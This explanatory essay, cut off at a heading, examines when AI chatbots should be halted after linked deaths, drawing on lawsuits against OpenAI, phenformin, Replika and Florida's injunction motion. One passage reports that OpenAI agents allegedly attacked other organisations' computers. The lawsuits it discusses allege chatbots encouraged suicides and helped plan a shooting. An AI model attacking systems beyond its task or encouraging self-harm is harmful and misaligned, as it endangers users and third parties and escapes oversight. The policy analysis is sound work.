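# When to halt an AI system after deaths: attributing deaths and weighing unconfirmed signs of risk

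## What a halting rule has to specify

A halting rule sets out in advance when to take an AI system out of use because of harm to people. The need for one is clearest after a death. The family or the police find that the person who died had been using an AI system, often a chatbot, in the weeks before, and the company denies that its product was the cause. Millions of other people still use the system, many of them to their benefit. A court may take years to settle what happened, and somebody has to decide in the meantime whether to keep the system running.

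Such disputes are now common. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides* lists lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, over several suicides, a killing followed by a suicide, and a mass shooting. The lawsuits' claims about ChatGPT's part in the deaths are allegations.

A halt is any withdrawal of a system from use, whether complete or limited to a version, a feature, a group of users or a place. The trigger is the condition that requires or permits a halt.

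Few usable halting rules exist. Perez (2026), in *The Law of Stop*, had two language models code some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, most of which involved no deaths, and found no stop of any sort in roughly 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents retained. That figure is little guide to how many of those systems should have stopped. The same work's survey of forty governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam is more informative. Seven contain binding duties to stop a system, and none fully specifies when operation may resume. Companies' own commitments can be just as vague. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 assessment of developers' published policies, faults one framework for committing its developer to "pause development when necessary" without specifying what would make a pause necessary.

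### The seven elements

A rule that people can apply under pressure has to fix seven things:

1. Which event counts. It might be a newspaper report, a lawsuit, or only a coroner's finding.
2. By what causal test. The rule may ask whether the person would have lived without the system, whether the system contributed, or merely whether the person was using it.
3. On what strength of evidence, from reasonable suspicion up to near certainty.
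4. At what number or rate. One death may be enough, or five in a year, or more deaths per million users than one would expect.
5. What the operator switches off.
6. Who decides.
7. What permits a restart.

Perez uses four dimensions: what can be interrupted, who may stop it, what evidence justifies the stop, and whose knowledge counts. A rule about deaths has to divide the question of evidence further, because people who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about whether to count it, what "caused" means, how sure to be, and how many deaths are enough to justify a stop.

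The event, the causal test and the standard of evidence together separate a linked death from an attributable one. A linked death is one that someone has reported together with use of an AI system, with nothing yet settled about cause. If a man dies by suicide and his sister finds months of chatbot conversations on his phone, his death is linked. It becomes attributable when someone judges, by a stated causal test and standard of evidence, that the system caused it or contributed to it. A coroner asked whether the conversations probably contributed may attribute the death to the system, while a coroner who has to be sure that the man would otherwise have lived may not, even with the same records.

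An invented rule for an invented chatbot shows how much hangs on each element:

> If coroners find within twelve months that the chatbot probably contributed to the suicides of three users, the company must switch off its companion mode for users under 18 until an independent panel approves a fix.

Suppose that in one year families and newspapers link nine suicides to the chatbot. Coroners have finished investigating four of them and found in two that the chatbot probably contributed. The rule requires three such findings, so companion mode stays on. If the rule required only two, the mode would be turned off. If it required three reports instead of three findings, the mode would have been turned off months earlier, at the third report. The count might drop to zero if coroners had to find that the user would have lived without the chatbot, or rise to four if they only had to find that it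 possibly contributed. The last three elements of the rule determine what a halt achieves. If most of the dead were adults, a halt for minors would not have protected them. If the rule says that the company "may" act, the company can leave the mode on after three findings. If the rule doesn't provide for a panel, the company can turn the mode back on the next morning.

A halting rule based on a rate instead of a count can give yet another result. Suppose the chatbot has ten million users, and 10 in every 100,000 comparable non-users die by suicide each year. We would then expect a baseline of 1,000 suicides a year among users even if the chatbot made no difference. If 1,100 users die by suicide, the relative risk (the rate among users divided by the rate among comparable non-users) is 1.1, and there are 100 excess deaths, or deaths above the baseline. Nobody could identify which deaths were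 the excess ones, and the nine reported in newspapers need not be among them. If 900 users die by suicide, the relative risk is 0.9, and a rule based on rates would leave the chatbot running even though a rule based on reports would halt it that same year.

Epidemiologists make this kind of comparison. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) describes their work as evaluating whether exposure in a population is associated with a change in how often a disease occurs. It adds that most such studies are observational and cannot control who is exposed, so the result depends heavily on whether the groups are comparable.

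Without a baseline, the nine linked deaths are a signal, which is a pattern in reports or data that suggests a harm nobody has confirmed. A rule can treat a signal as grounds for a halt or only for an inquiry.

Real proposals are as sensitive to these choices as the invented one. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) sets out eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents to raise at international level and applies them to ten incidents on paper. Chatbot conversations that harmed users' mental health fell below the severity threshold when assessed one at a time, but crossed it when the criteria pooled incidents with a shared root cause. Raising an incident is a milder step than halting a system, but a halting rule also has to specify whether to assess cases singly or in clusters. The existing legal frameworks that Gomez and colleagues examined assess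 incidents one at a time.

### What the operator switches off, and who switches it back on

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, drew up a taxonomy of ways to restrict an AI model after release. They had catastrophes in mind, but most of the measures suit smaller harms too. Arranged by what the operator withdraws, the main forms are these:

| Withdrawn | What the operator does | What keeps running |
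|---|---|---|
| A group of users | Blocks some accounts, or everyone except an approved list | The service for everyone else |
| A place | Blocks access from one country | The service elsewhere |
| A feature | Switches off, say, companion mode or the power to act through other software | The rest of the product |
| A use | Forbids a high-stakes application and bans customers who break the rule | Other uses |
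| A version | Retires one model and moves users to an older or newer one | The other versions |
| The whole system | Takes it off the market, sometimes until an independent review approves its return | Nothing |

O'Brien and colleagues also include caps on prompts per hour and filters on outputs. These are alternatives to a halt because they slow or alter a system without withdrawing it. Redesign is another alternative. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), a study of responses to AI incidents, found design changes in 112 of them, or 10.57 per cent.

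Providers already have some of the tools needed to halt a system. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes graduated measures, from limiting the rate of requests to suspending one customer, retiring one model version or closing the platform, and finds that four vendors offer some of them. Much of what they offer is designed for planned retirement with advance notice to customers, which is of little use in the week after a death. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, in this way. According to IBTimes UK's *Woman, 31, Tragically Passes After ChatGPT Allegedly Assures Her*, the company announced the retirement on 29 January 2026 and removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, while ChatGPT remained available.

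Withdrawing a model completely is easiest soon after its release. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its model Galactica after three days because it made things up. O'Brien and colleagues observe that neither had been out long enough for other products to depend on it, and they worry that companies will hesitate more to withdraw a model that many products depend on. Their scheme also assumes that the developer controls access. If anyone can download the model and run it, most of these restrictions are unenforceable.

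An operator can withdraw a system from one group of users only if it can tell who belongs to that group. In June 2026 the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to bar foreign nationals from two of them, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. No death was involved. As Perez recounts, Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Access returned in stages, ending on 1 July, after the company had trained a filter against the method of bypassing its safeguards that the government had cited. The invented rule above has the same weakness, because a company that does not know which users are under 18 cannot switch off companion mode for them alone.

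O'Brien and colleagues describe several arrangements for who decides. Software can trigger a restriction automatically where people would be too slow. Authority can also be spread widely, as on Toyota's production line, where any worker can pull a cord to stop the line. Their fullest example is the pausing of Covid-19 vaccine and drug trials. When a participant fell ill, whether or not the product was responsible, the investigator reported it to the sponsoring company, which told the regulator and an independent safety board. Either the company or the board could pause the trial. The board then investigated and recommended a restart, a slow restart with more testing, or no restart, and regulators reviewed its advice. AstraZeneca needed the agreement of regulators in five countries to continue one trial. One party's concern about an unexplained illness was enough to pause a trial, but restarting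 it required an investigation and several consents. A rule for AI systems could also make restarting harder than stopping, or it could do the opposite.

### Four routes from a system to a death

In *Death by AI*, Tuovinen searched three public databases for fatal and near-fatal incidents and sorted them into five categories: robots, essential services, hazardous guidance, algorithmic recommendations and conversational agents. To determine cause, it helps to sort them instead by what comes between the system and the death. Four routes from system to death cover most of the disputed cases.

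The shortest route to a death is physical control, as when an automated car hits a pedestrian. Well over 30 of the incidents that Tuovinen found were fatal accidents with autonomous or partly autonomous vehicles. A second route is mistaken advice, where someone acts on wrong information about, for instance, medication. Bowen Wan's parents allege that this happened to their daughter, in a suit that Business Standard describes. A third is encouragement or reinforcement, where a chatbot affirms a user's wish to die, or feeds a delusion, over weeks of conversation. A fourth is helping a person who kills others, as a widow alleges ChatGPT did in her suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University.

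A single case can involve two routes. For example, the lawsuit over a killing in Greenwich, Connecticut, alleges that ChatGPT worsened a man's mental health crisis before he killed his mother and then himself. Some deaths fit none of the four routes, such as those that might follow when an institution acts on an algorithm's ranking of patients for liver transplants.

Attribution generally gets harder when a human choice stands between the system and the death. After a collision, investigators can examine the car and work out whether earlier braking would have saved the pedestrian. After a suicide, they can read the transcript, but illness, grief or debt may also have influenced the person's decision, and they cannot test what the person would have done without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues found that the question "would this harm have occurred but for the AI?" cannot be answered for an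 individual interaction. When a user kills someone else, the user's intention is a further cause, and the user might have found the same help elsewhere.

This tendency has exceptions in both directions. In many of the Tesla crashes that Tuovinen collected, it is unclear whether Autopilot was on. But in some of the clearest cases in the same survey, people died because they followed directions from a navigation app, although all of them chose to do so.

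The routes also differ in which causal questions people dispute. Green, Freedman and Gordis (2011), in *Reference Guide on Epidemiology*, a chapter written for judges, distinguish general causation, whether an agent can cause a disease at all, from specific causation, whether it did so in a particular individual. For example, smoking can cause lung cancer, but it may not have caused the cancer of a particular smoker who also worked with asbestos. People dispute both questions about chatbots and suicide, whereas investigators of car deaths argue only about the particular crash, since nobody doubts that a car can kill.

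### The two errors and the four views

A halting rule can fail in two ways. It under-triggers when it leaves a system running although a halt would have prevented more harm than it caused. It over-triggers when it halts a system and the halt does more harm than continued use would have done. Perez illustrates both failures with the red stop button beside an escalator. In February 2026 a man fell and was caught in the steps of an escalator at a station near Boston. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes without pressing the button, and he died ten days later. But pressing the button needlessly can throw riders off their feet.

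Both definitions depend on consequences, not blame. An operator who halts a chatbot that contributed to a death could still be over-triggering if the halt cuts off a larger number of people whom the chatbot was keeping alive. O'Brien and colleagues warn that a sudden shutdown could cause deaths in some industries, so they want developers and their customers to agree on fallback systems beforehand.

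There are four main views on what should trigger a halt. The first is that a system should be halted only after someone has established that it caused the deaths. OpenAI made a similar argument about liability when, according to Hindustan Times, it attributed the suicide of 16-year-old Adam Raine to his misuse of ChatGPT. The second is that credible warning signs are enough, because proof may come only after more people have died. The third is that a system should be halted only if its users die at a higher rate than comparable people, regardless of individual cases. The fourth is that dangerous behaviour or abilities revealed by tests and monitoring should trigger a halt before anyone dies. Similarly, in the developers' policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the conditions for halting deployment refer to what a model can do.

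## The view that causation must be established first

On this view, a linked death is a reason to investigate an AI system but not yet a reason to halt it. The arguments for this come mostly from OpenAI's lawyers, who are resisting claims for damages, and from commentators who think that families and journalists blame chatbots too quickly. Carried over to halts, they make the following case:

1. Suicide and violence have many causes, and a person in danger often has several of them before ever opening a chatbot.
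2. A chat log shows what the user and the chatbot wrote. It doesn't show what the user would have done without the chatbot.
3. When millions of people use a product, some of them will die soon after using it for reasons that have nothing to do with it.
4. A halt takes something useful away from everyone else, at once and with certainty.
5. An operator who halts a system over a linked death therefore accepts a certain loss for a benefit that may be nil. It should first find out whether the system causes such deaths.

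The way linked deaths come to light strengthens this case. Families search the phones of relatives who have died, but nobody does the same for people who wrote similar things to a chatbot and lived. We therefore don't know how often such conversations precede a death, or how often they help to prevent one. Shocking logs would occasionally be found even if the chatbot had no effect on the number of suicides.

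A complete halt would also be a loss to other users. OpenAI said in September 2025 that about three-quarters of ChatGPT conversations were requests for writing or practical advice.

If establishing causation means being certain that a particular person would have lived without the chatbot, no operator would ever halt one over a suicide, because Gomez and colleagues found that nobody can establish that. A more defensible version of the view requires only good evidence of general causation, or a careful finding that the system probably contributed to particular deaths.

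### OpenAI's answer in the Raine case

The teenager Adam Raine died in April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from confiding in his family.

According to Claims Journal (2025), OpenAI's lawyers wrote in the company's November 2025 answer that Adam's full chat history shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. They said he had told the chatbot that his recurring suicidal thoughts went back several years before he first used it. They also said ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources or to people he trusted more than 100 times. According to the lawyers, Adam had written that people around him had ignored his repeated requests for help, and he had said that he found detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including on another AI platform.

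The earlier suicidal thoughts are the strongest of this evidence, because they make it more likely that he would have died even without ChatGPT. But ChatGPT could still have contributed, since months of conversation may be especially likely to affect someone already at risk, for better or worse. The 100 referrals are weaker evidence because they show only that ChatGPT's output included good advice. The parents allege that the same conversations also included encouragement, and we can't learn which messages mattered to him by counting the good ones.

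OpenAI's reading of the log, that ChatGPT didn't cause the death, also conflicts with the second step of the argument above. If a chat log can't show what would have happened otherwise, it can't show whether ChatGPT caused the death. Anyone who relies on that step should say that the cause is unknown.

OpenAI's other main defence, in a statement quoted by TechSpot, was that Adam's misuse or unforeseeable use of ChatGPT caused or contributed to the harm. The terms of service forbid users to ask for advice about self-harm and warn them not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act".

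The misuse defence concerns blame. If misuse of ChatGPT contributed to the death, then ChatGPT was part of what led to it, whoever was at fault. OpenAI has not conceded this by raising the defence, because defendants often plead defences that are inconsistent with each other. But someone deciding whether to halt the system wants to know whether other people will die, and that risk remains if other teenagers could easily repeat the misuse.

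### The Florida State University suits

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. Vandana Joshi, whose husband was killed, sued OpenAI in May 2026, and other suits followed. An OpenAI spokesman said at the time that ChatGPT had given factual answers available from many public sources and had not encouraged harmful activity (Fortune, 2026).

The company has since asked a federal court to dismiss the suits. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* (Curley, 2026) describes one motion, in which OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the attack. In an October motion against three of the suits, OpenAI argued that chatbots are not liable when a criminal uses factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product, let alone a defective one (Field, 2026,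 in Law360). The plaintiffs amended their claims, and in November OpenAI asked the court to dismiss those too, arguing that established law does not recognise such claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026).

Even if all these defences succeeded in court, they would have very different implications for a halt. Whether ChatGPT is legally a product does not affect whether switching it off would save lives. The gunman's guilt does not settle that question either, because a person can be fully responsible for a crime he needed help to commit. Whether OpenAI could have known of his plan is relevant to its fault and to whether better monitoring could have caught him, but it does not determine whether ChatGPT made the attack more likely or more deadly.

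The argument about factual information is relevant to whether to halt a system. If the gunman could have found the same facts with a search engine, taking ChatGPT away from him would have changed little, and taking it away from everyone would prevent few future attacks. Brown (2026) adds in *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* that the gunman's questions did not obviously reveal a murderous purpose and that the answers were neutral.

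Prosecutors describe the exchange differently. According to Fortune, they say ChatGPT advised the gunman on where and when he would find the most victims and on which weapon to use. Advice tailored to one person's plan is harder to find than the separate facts behind it. Joshi's complaint is also about the conversations as a whole. According to CyberScoop, she alleges that he had asked about suicide several times in the preceding months and, shortly before the attack, had uploaded photographs of guns and asked how to operate them. Each question might look harmless on its own even if the whole series would not. The court has to decide whether these allegations amount to a legal claim, which is separate from whether they are true.

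An earlier Florida case shows that such a decision settles little about cause. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, whose app lets users talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In May 2025 the judge rejected the company's free-speech defence for the time being, according to an Associated Press report carried by WUFT (2025), and let claims for negligence and a defective product go ahead. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, notes that a ruling of this kind tests only whether the plaintiff has pleaded a proper claim. The judge did not find that the app caused the death, so the ruling would not meet this view's standard.

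### Predicting a suicide and explaining one

Techdirt's *Before We Blame AI For Suicide* is the fullest public statement of the sceptical case about suicide. It starts from the point that clinicians are bad at predicting suicide. Igor Galynker, a psychiatrist in New York, lost three patients to suicide in nearly forty years of practice, and none had told him they intended to harm themselves. According to one literature review, about half of people who died by suicide had denied any such intent in the preceding week or month. The essay also describes a woman who attempted suicide after a mood came over her within one evening. If her psychiatrist had asked at their last session, she would truthfully have denied any thought of suicide.

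From this, Techdirt concludes that critics of chatbots claim to know something that experts admit they don't know. Saying that a chatbot caused a death implies that the person's hopelessness would have lifted without the chatbot, and the essay finds no evidence for that. It says that people in distress look for somewhere to talk and often end up using a chatbot. If so, chatbot use and suicide will be correlated even if neither causes the other. The essay acknowledges that some conversations could make a crisis worse.

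Research supports the essay more broadly than the experience of a few clinicians does. *Risk Factors for Suicidal Thoughts and Behaviors* (2017), a meta-analysis by Joseph Franklin and colleagues, pooled fifty years of studies that measured possible risk factors and then followed people to see who later had suicidal thoughts, attempted suicide or died by suicide. The known risk factors predicted these outcomes only slightly better than chance, and prediction had not improved over that time.

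That is a good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know from one log why its author died, but it gives little reason to think that chatbots have no effect. A strong cause of a rare event can be almost useless for predicting it. Suppose a million people include 100,000 users of a chatbot that doubles their yearly risk of suicide from 10 to 20 in 100,000. In a year, 20 users die by suicide, along with 90 of the 900,000 non-users. Ten of the deaths among users would not have happened without the chatbot.

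This knowledge would barely help predict who dies by suicide. Suppose one of the 20 users who died is paired at random with one of the 99,980 who didn't, and someone guesses which is which using only their chatbot use, tossing a coin when the two are alike. The guess will be right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss alone. In a prediction study, a chatbot that caused half of the suicides among its users would therefore look much like the weak risk factors that Franklin and colleagues found.

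Techdirt's evidence also fits the chatbot cases imperfectly because Galynker's patients had told him nothing, whereas Adam Raine, by OpenAI's own account, had told ChatGPT about his suicidal thoughts. Raine's parents allege that the company's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages. The difficulty of spotting silent patients is little help in judging how a chatbot should respond to a user who has disclosed the danger, or whether a different response would have helped.

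A defender of the view can accept all this. The doubled risk in the example is an assumption, and the prediction would be just as weak if the chatbot had no effect or saved lives. Someone has to compare users with similar non-users to find out which is true, and the defender asks only that they do so before the operator halts the system. This is a fair reply about general causation, but the argument then depends on whether anyone can make that comparison, and how soon.

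### Who holds the evidence

The companies hold much of the evidence. OpenAI has the conversations of users who died and of users who lived, its own safety tests, and the records of what its monitoring flagged, while a family has only one person's phone. If a halt requires proof of causation, a company that controls most of the evidence gains by not looking, or by not publishing what it finds.

The Raine case shows a milder form of the problem. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI complained that the parents had quoted selected portions of the chats, which needed more context. It then submitted the transcripts to the court under seal, which kept that context from the public. OpenAI cited privacy, a fair reason given what the transcripts contain. It later said that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed.

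Defenders reply that disclosure can supply the missing evidence without lowering the standard of proof. A court can order a company to hand over records, and a regulator could require it to give researchers data on users in distress. Defenders can also point out that relatives and doctors hold other evidence, about illness, school, family and earlier suicide attempts. OpenAI asked the Raines for a list of everyone who had supervised Adam in the previous five years, footage of his memorial services and the names of those who attended. Edelson called the requests "despicable", but a serious inquiry into other causes would need some information of that kind.

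Disclosure would help, but lawsuits often end before they produce a finding. Techdirt itself notes that many of these suits are settled, because companies don't want their names in headlines about suicide. Rinkerman records that the parties in one case against Character Technologies told the court in January 2026 that they had agreed in principle to settle. If a halt requires a court to find causation, a company can prevent it by paying the plaintiffs to settle. That may be a good outcome for the family, but later users don't learn whether the system caused the death. A defender of the view therefore does better to rely on coroners or independent studies, which a settlement can't stop.

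Establishing causation in court also takes time. In the Raine case, OpenAI filed its answer, an early step in a lawsuit, seven months after the death. A California court has since combined several ChatGPT mental-health cases into a single proceeding, and according to OpenAI, plaintiffs' lawyers have said they intend to file more. Combining the cases may bring out evidence that no single family could obtain, but it is unlikely to do so quickly.

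### A standard made for damages

A civil court awarding damages decides, after a death has happened, whether one party should pay the other. A mistake in either direction costs somebody money, so it makes sense to ask which account is more likely true. A decision about a halt concerns future harm, and its two possible mistakes can differ greatly in severity. If suspending a feature for a month would do users little harm and there is a one-in-five chance that the feature is contributing to deaths, requiring proof that it more likely than not causes them gives a needless suspension the same weight as a failure to prevent deaths.

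Courts sometimes act before a trial has settled the facts. *Florida attorney general asks judge to halt new OpenAI model development* (Kveglis, 2026) reports that the attorney general asked for such a step in September 2026, when he sought a temporary injunction against OpenAI. Companies and safety boards also paused Covid-19 vaccine trials first and investigated afterwards.

The best reply is that a chatbot halted temporarily, until the evidence is clear, could stay halted for years. Investigators in a vaccine trial can often reach a conclusion within weeks because they have a comparison group and a safety board with access to the data, and a chatbot has neither. The lack of evidence that prevents families from proving harm would also prevent the company from proving safety. A halt would also take away an established chatbot that users already depend on, whereas trial participants are trying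 something new, and some users in distress may have nowhere else to turn.

This reply is a good argument against halts with no end date, and is strongest against switching off a general-purpose chatbot for everyone. It is much weaker against suspending one feature for one group of users for a fixed period, with a decision at the end whatever the evidence by then. Most people would keep the service they had, so the certain loss that the argument relies on would be small. A defender could still object that a lonely teenager who loses a companion chatbot may move to another with fewer safeguards, but that is also a causal claim that nobody has established.

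## The view that credible warning signs are enough

People who hold this view would halt a system once there is good reason to suspect that it contributes to deaths, and investigate afterwards. They point out that an inquiry may take years and that, if the system does contribute to deaths, more people will die in the meantime. Those deaths can't be undone, whereas an operator who suspends a feature by mistake can switch it on again.

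On this view, even a low probability of harm can justify a halt, as long as the halt itself would cause few deaths. Suppose that a companion feature, if it is harmful, contributes to two deaths a month. Suspending it would lead to one death every ten months, because a few users would lose a source of support. The suspension then saves lives on average if the chance that the feature is harmful is above 5 per cent, since 5 per cent of two deaths a month is one death in ten months. If the only way to halt the feature were to switch off the whole chatbot, and this led to one death a month, the chance would have to be above 50 per cent. The threshold is the number of deaths a month the halt would cause, divided by the number it would prevent if the suspicion were right.

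An operator who follows this rule will often halt harmless features. If it suspends ten such features, each with a 10 per cent chance of being harmful, it should expect nine to be harmless. The ten halts together result in one additional death a month, while the one justified halt prevents two. Someone who looked only at the nine mistakes would think the policy had failed.

All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but the example shows that irreversibility alone can't justify halting early. A death that follows from a halt is as irreversible as one that follows from a chatbot, so the case for halting early depends on the halt being narrow and short enough to cause fewer deaths than it prevents.

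This view also needs a standard for what makes a warning sign credible. Alarming chat logs would turn up even if chatbots caused no deaths, so a rule that counted every one as credible would keep every popular chatbot suspended permanently. Statistical tests can help separate a real signal from this background, but regulators usually have to decide with less evidence. An American health secretary faced such a decision in 1977.

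### Phenformin

Phenformin, a diabetes pill, could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it. In October 1976 a committee of outside advisers recommended taking it off the US market. The following April the Health Research Group, a consumer organisation, petitioned for an immediate suspension. In May the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) instead began the ordinary procedure for withdrawing a drug, which allowed the manufacturers a hearing and could easily last more than a year.

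Federal drug law gave the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare a faster route. If he found an "imminent hazard to the public health", he could suspend a drug first and offer the hearing afterwards. Joseph Califano made that finding in July 1977, the first time a secretary had used the power. He considered five things:

1. How severe the harm could be while the ordinary procedure ran its course.
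2. How likely the drug was to cause that harm in the meantime.
3. What risk patients would run if they lost the drug at once, given the other treatments available.
4. How likely it was that the ordinary procedure would end in withdrawal anyway.
5. Whether anything short of suspension would protect the public.

A danger could therefore be "imminent" without being hours away. A federal appeals court had already decided in a 1972 pesticide case that a substantial likelihood of serious harm during the year or two of formal proceedings was enough.

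Officials put the rate of lactic acidosis at between 0.25 and 4 cases per 1,000 users a year. With half of the cases fatal, that comes to between 12 and 200 deaths a year per 100,000 users. More than 300,000 Americans were taking the drug, so the total could have been anywhere from about 40 to more than 600 deaths a year. Defenders of phenformin argued that the risk was much lower in properly chosen patients, and the label already warned doctors not to give it to people with kidney disease. Califano thought the warnings had not worked well enough. Doctors and patients who wanted the drug to stay available sued, and in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977) a federal court refused to block the suspension. The FDA made the withdrawal permanent in 1978.

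Califano could act without settling whether the true figure was 40 or 600, because other treatments existed and even the low figure was hard to justify. He delayed the suspension for 90 days after announcing it to give patients time to change treatment, and he let a few patients who could not manage without phenformin keep getting it.

Phenformin is a limited precedent for chatbots because general causation was largely settled. Few people doubted that the drug could cause lactic acidosis, and the dispute was about how often it did and in whom. Someone who would halt a system only after good evidence of general causation could therefore approve of Califano's decision. The decision is a precedent for acting before formal proceedings end, but not for acting while nobody knows whether the product kills anyone.

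### Replika

Italy's data protection authority came closer to the stronger claim in February 2023, when it ordered the American company Luka to stop processing the personal data of Italian users of Replika, its AI companion app. A chatbot can't hold a conversation without processing what the user writes, so the order amounted to halting Replika in Italy. Nobody had proved that Replika had caused a death, and the authority did not claim that it had.

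The authority relied on press reports of tests of the app and on app store reviews in which users complained of sexual content. Replika asked new users for a name, an email address and a gender but did not check their age, and it did not block users who said they were children. The authority was also worried that an app designed to affect people's moods could increase the risks to children and emotionally fragile adults. It gave Luka 20 days to report how it had responded.

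The order's legal basis was narrower than these worries. The authority found that Luka was probably breaking data protection law, partly because children can't validly agree to the kind of contract the company seemed to rely on. The danger to users explained the urgency. If an app had good age checks and a proper privacy notice, a regulator with the same worries would have had much weaker legal grounds to act.

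In June 2023 the authority lifted the halt on conditions that included age checks. In 2025, after a full investigation, it fined Luka 5 million euros for breaches. If it had waited until then to act, children would have had two more years of unrestricted access.

The halt lasted less than five months, which is some evidence that a temporary halt of a chatbot need not last for years. It ended quickly because the authority asked for changes that it could check and that Luka could make in weeks, and never tried to find out whether Replika harmed people. A halt that can end only when someone has determined whether the product caused harm is far more likely to become permanent. But a company can meet a checkable condition without making the product any safer for the adults who still use it.

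### Florida's motion

On 28 September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, asked a state court in Highlands County for a temporary injunction against OpenAI, an order that would apply until the trial of the lawsuit he had filed in June. WPTV (2026) lists six requests. OpenAI would have to:

- stop developing new models without independent safeguards and approval by a third party;
- close ChatGPT to under-18s in the state;
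- collect no data from children under 13 unless it reliably checks ages and can verify that a parent has agreed;
- stop marketing ChatGPT as safe, reliable or accurate, and warn users of its risks at every login;
- stop ChatGPT from presenting itself as having feelings or consciousness, or from using the first person at all;
- stop prolonging conversations to keep users engaged.

Only the second request would take a system already in use away from anyone. The last two would require a redesign, and the first concerns models that don't yet exist. The Blaze's *OpenAI called its chatbot an 'existential risk.'* (2026) reports that existing models could remain active, but doesn't name them. Adults in Florida would therefore keep the versions of ChatGPT they have now. The Blaze also describes the first request as a ban on releasing new models in the state, whereas WPTV and Kveglis describe a ban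 on developing them. A ban on development would reach much further, because a company can't train a model for the rest of the world and leave it untrained for Florida.

Uthmeier cites three groups of harms, one of which is deaths and injuries. The Blaze lists allegations that ChatGPT gave minors information about suicide and self-harm, explained dangerous combinations of drugs, and helped plan a mass shooting and at least one homicide. OpenAI has denied responsibility for the Florida State University shooting in a statement quoted in Engadget's *Florida AG requests emergency order to stop OpenAI model development*.

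A second group concerns children more generally. Uthmeier cites research in which teenagers who spent more time on ChatGPT were lonelier and less sociable, but this is weak evidence of harm because loneliness may lead teenagers to use chatbots more. His point about access is stronger. OpenAI's rules exclude children under 13, but he says that the free version of ChatGPT doesn't verify age and that users of the paid version enter an age that it can't check.

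The third group concerns the behaviour of AI systems rather than deaths. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that Uthmeier cites a series of incidents in which OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks by themselves, attacked other organisations' computers. The targets included Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and US government websites. He also cites press reports that OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents of problematic behaviour by their models. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that most of those investigated so far are not known to have caused real-world harm.

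The requests don't match these harms very well. The agent incidents are a reason to restrict the development of new models, but they are weak evidence on whether ChatGPT endangers a depressed teenager. The alleged deaths involved models already in use, which adults could still use under the requests. The accused Florida State gunman was 20, so a ban on use by minors would not have kept ChatGPT from him. The request to stop offering ChatGPT to minors in Florida fits its evidence best.

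Uthmeier also argues for a low standard of proof. Someone who asks a Florida court for a temporary injunction normally has to show that they are substantially likely to win the case, that irreparable harm would follow without the order, and that other legal remedies would be inadequate. According to WPTV, Uthmeier says the state has to show only that it is substantially likely to win, because Florida's Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act expressly allows injunctions.

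"Winning the case" here means proving that OpenAI broke a consumer protection law. Hall Approved's *Florida District Courts of Appeal, 2019* describes an earlier case under the same law, against a business that had allegedly pushed indebted customers deeper into debt. The trial judge granted a temporary injunction after finding a substantial likelihood that the business's practices had deceived reasonable consumers, but later dissolved it in a dispute over whether the state had to plead actual damages. A court could similarly restrict OpenAI for exaggerating ChatGPT's safety without deciding whether ChatGPT contributed to any death, or refuse the injunction even if the judge thought it had contributed to several. So although the motion seeks to halt something before trial, a ruling on it would not show how courts treat warning signs of death.

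Uthmeier says that OpenAI has endorsed his request. Five days before he filed it, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the United Nations Security Council that AI companies should not train models unless they can make an "extremely strong case" for keeping them under human control. Altman's remark supports a pause in training, which OpenAI had already announced by then. Kveglis reports that the company said it would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards. Under Florida's proposal, a third party would have to approve them. But Altman's remark doesn't support taking ChatGPT away from minors, since it was about losing control of future models.

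OpenAI's spokesman told Walker and Lotz that the company wanted policies that apply "to the entire AI industry — not just one company". The point has some force for halts, even though a company in OpenAI's position would be expected to make it. If an order closed only ChatGPT to minors, some of them would move to other chatbots, and the order would prevent fewer deaths than its supporters hope.

No court had ruled on the motion by October 2026, as far as public reports show. Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech*, from that month, mentions the request but reports no decision. In the one earlier ruling, a federal judge sent the lawsuit back to state court in September because the federal court lacked jurisdiction, according to Mealey's *Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (2026).

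Califano's five questions make it easier to judge the request about minors. The possible harm is as severe as it was with phenformin. Nobody can give even a wide range for its likelihood, which is the biggest gap in Florida's case. The risk to teenagers who lose ChatGPT is also unknown, although most of them use it for homework or other ordinary purposes. Nobody knows whether a court will eventually order the same thing. The last question is whether a milder measure would be enough. OpenAI can argue that better age checks and stricter behaviour with teenagers might remove much of the danger while leaving the service on. Florida would have a good reply if it could show that OpenAI had already tried those measures and that they had failed, as Califano thought the warnings about phenformin had.

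### Eight more states

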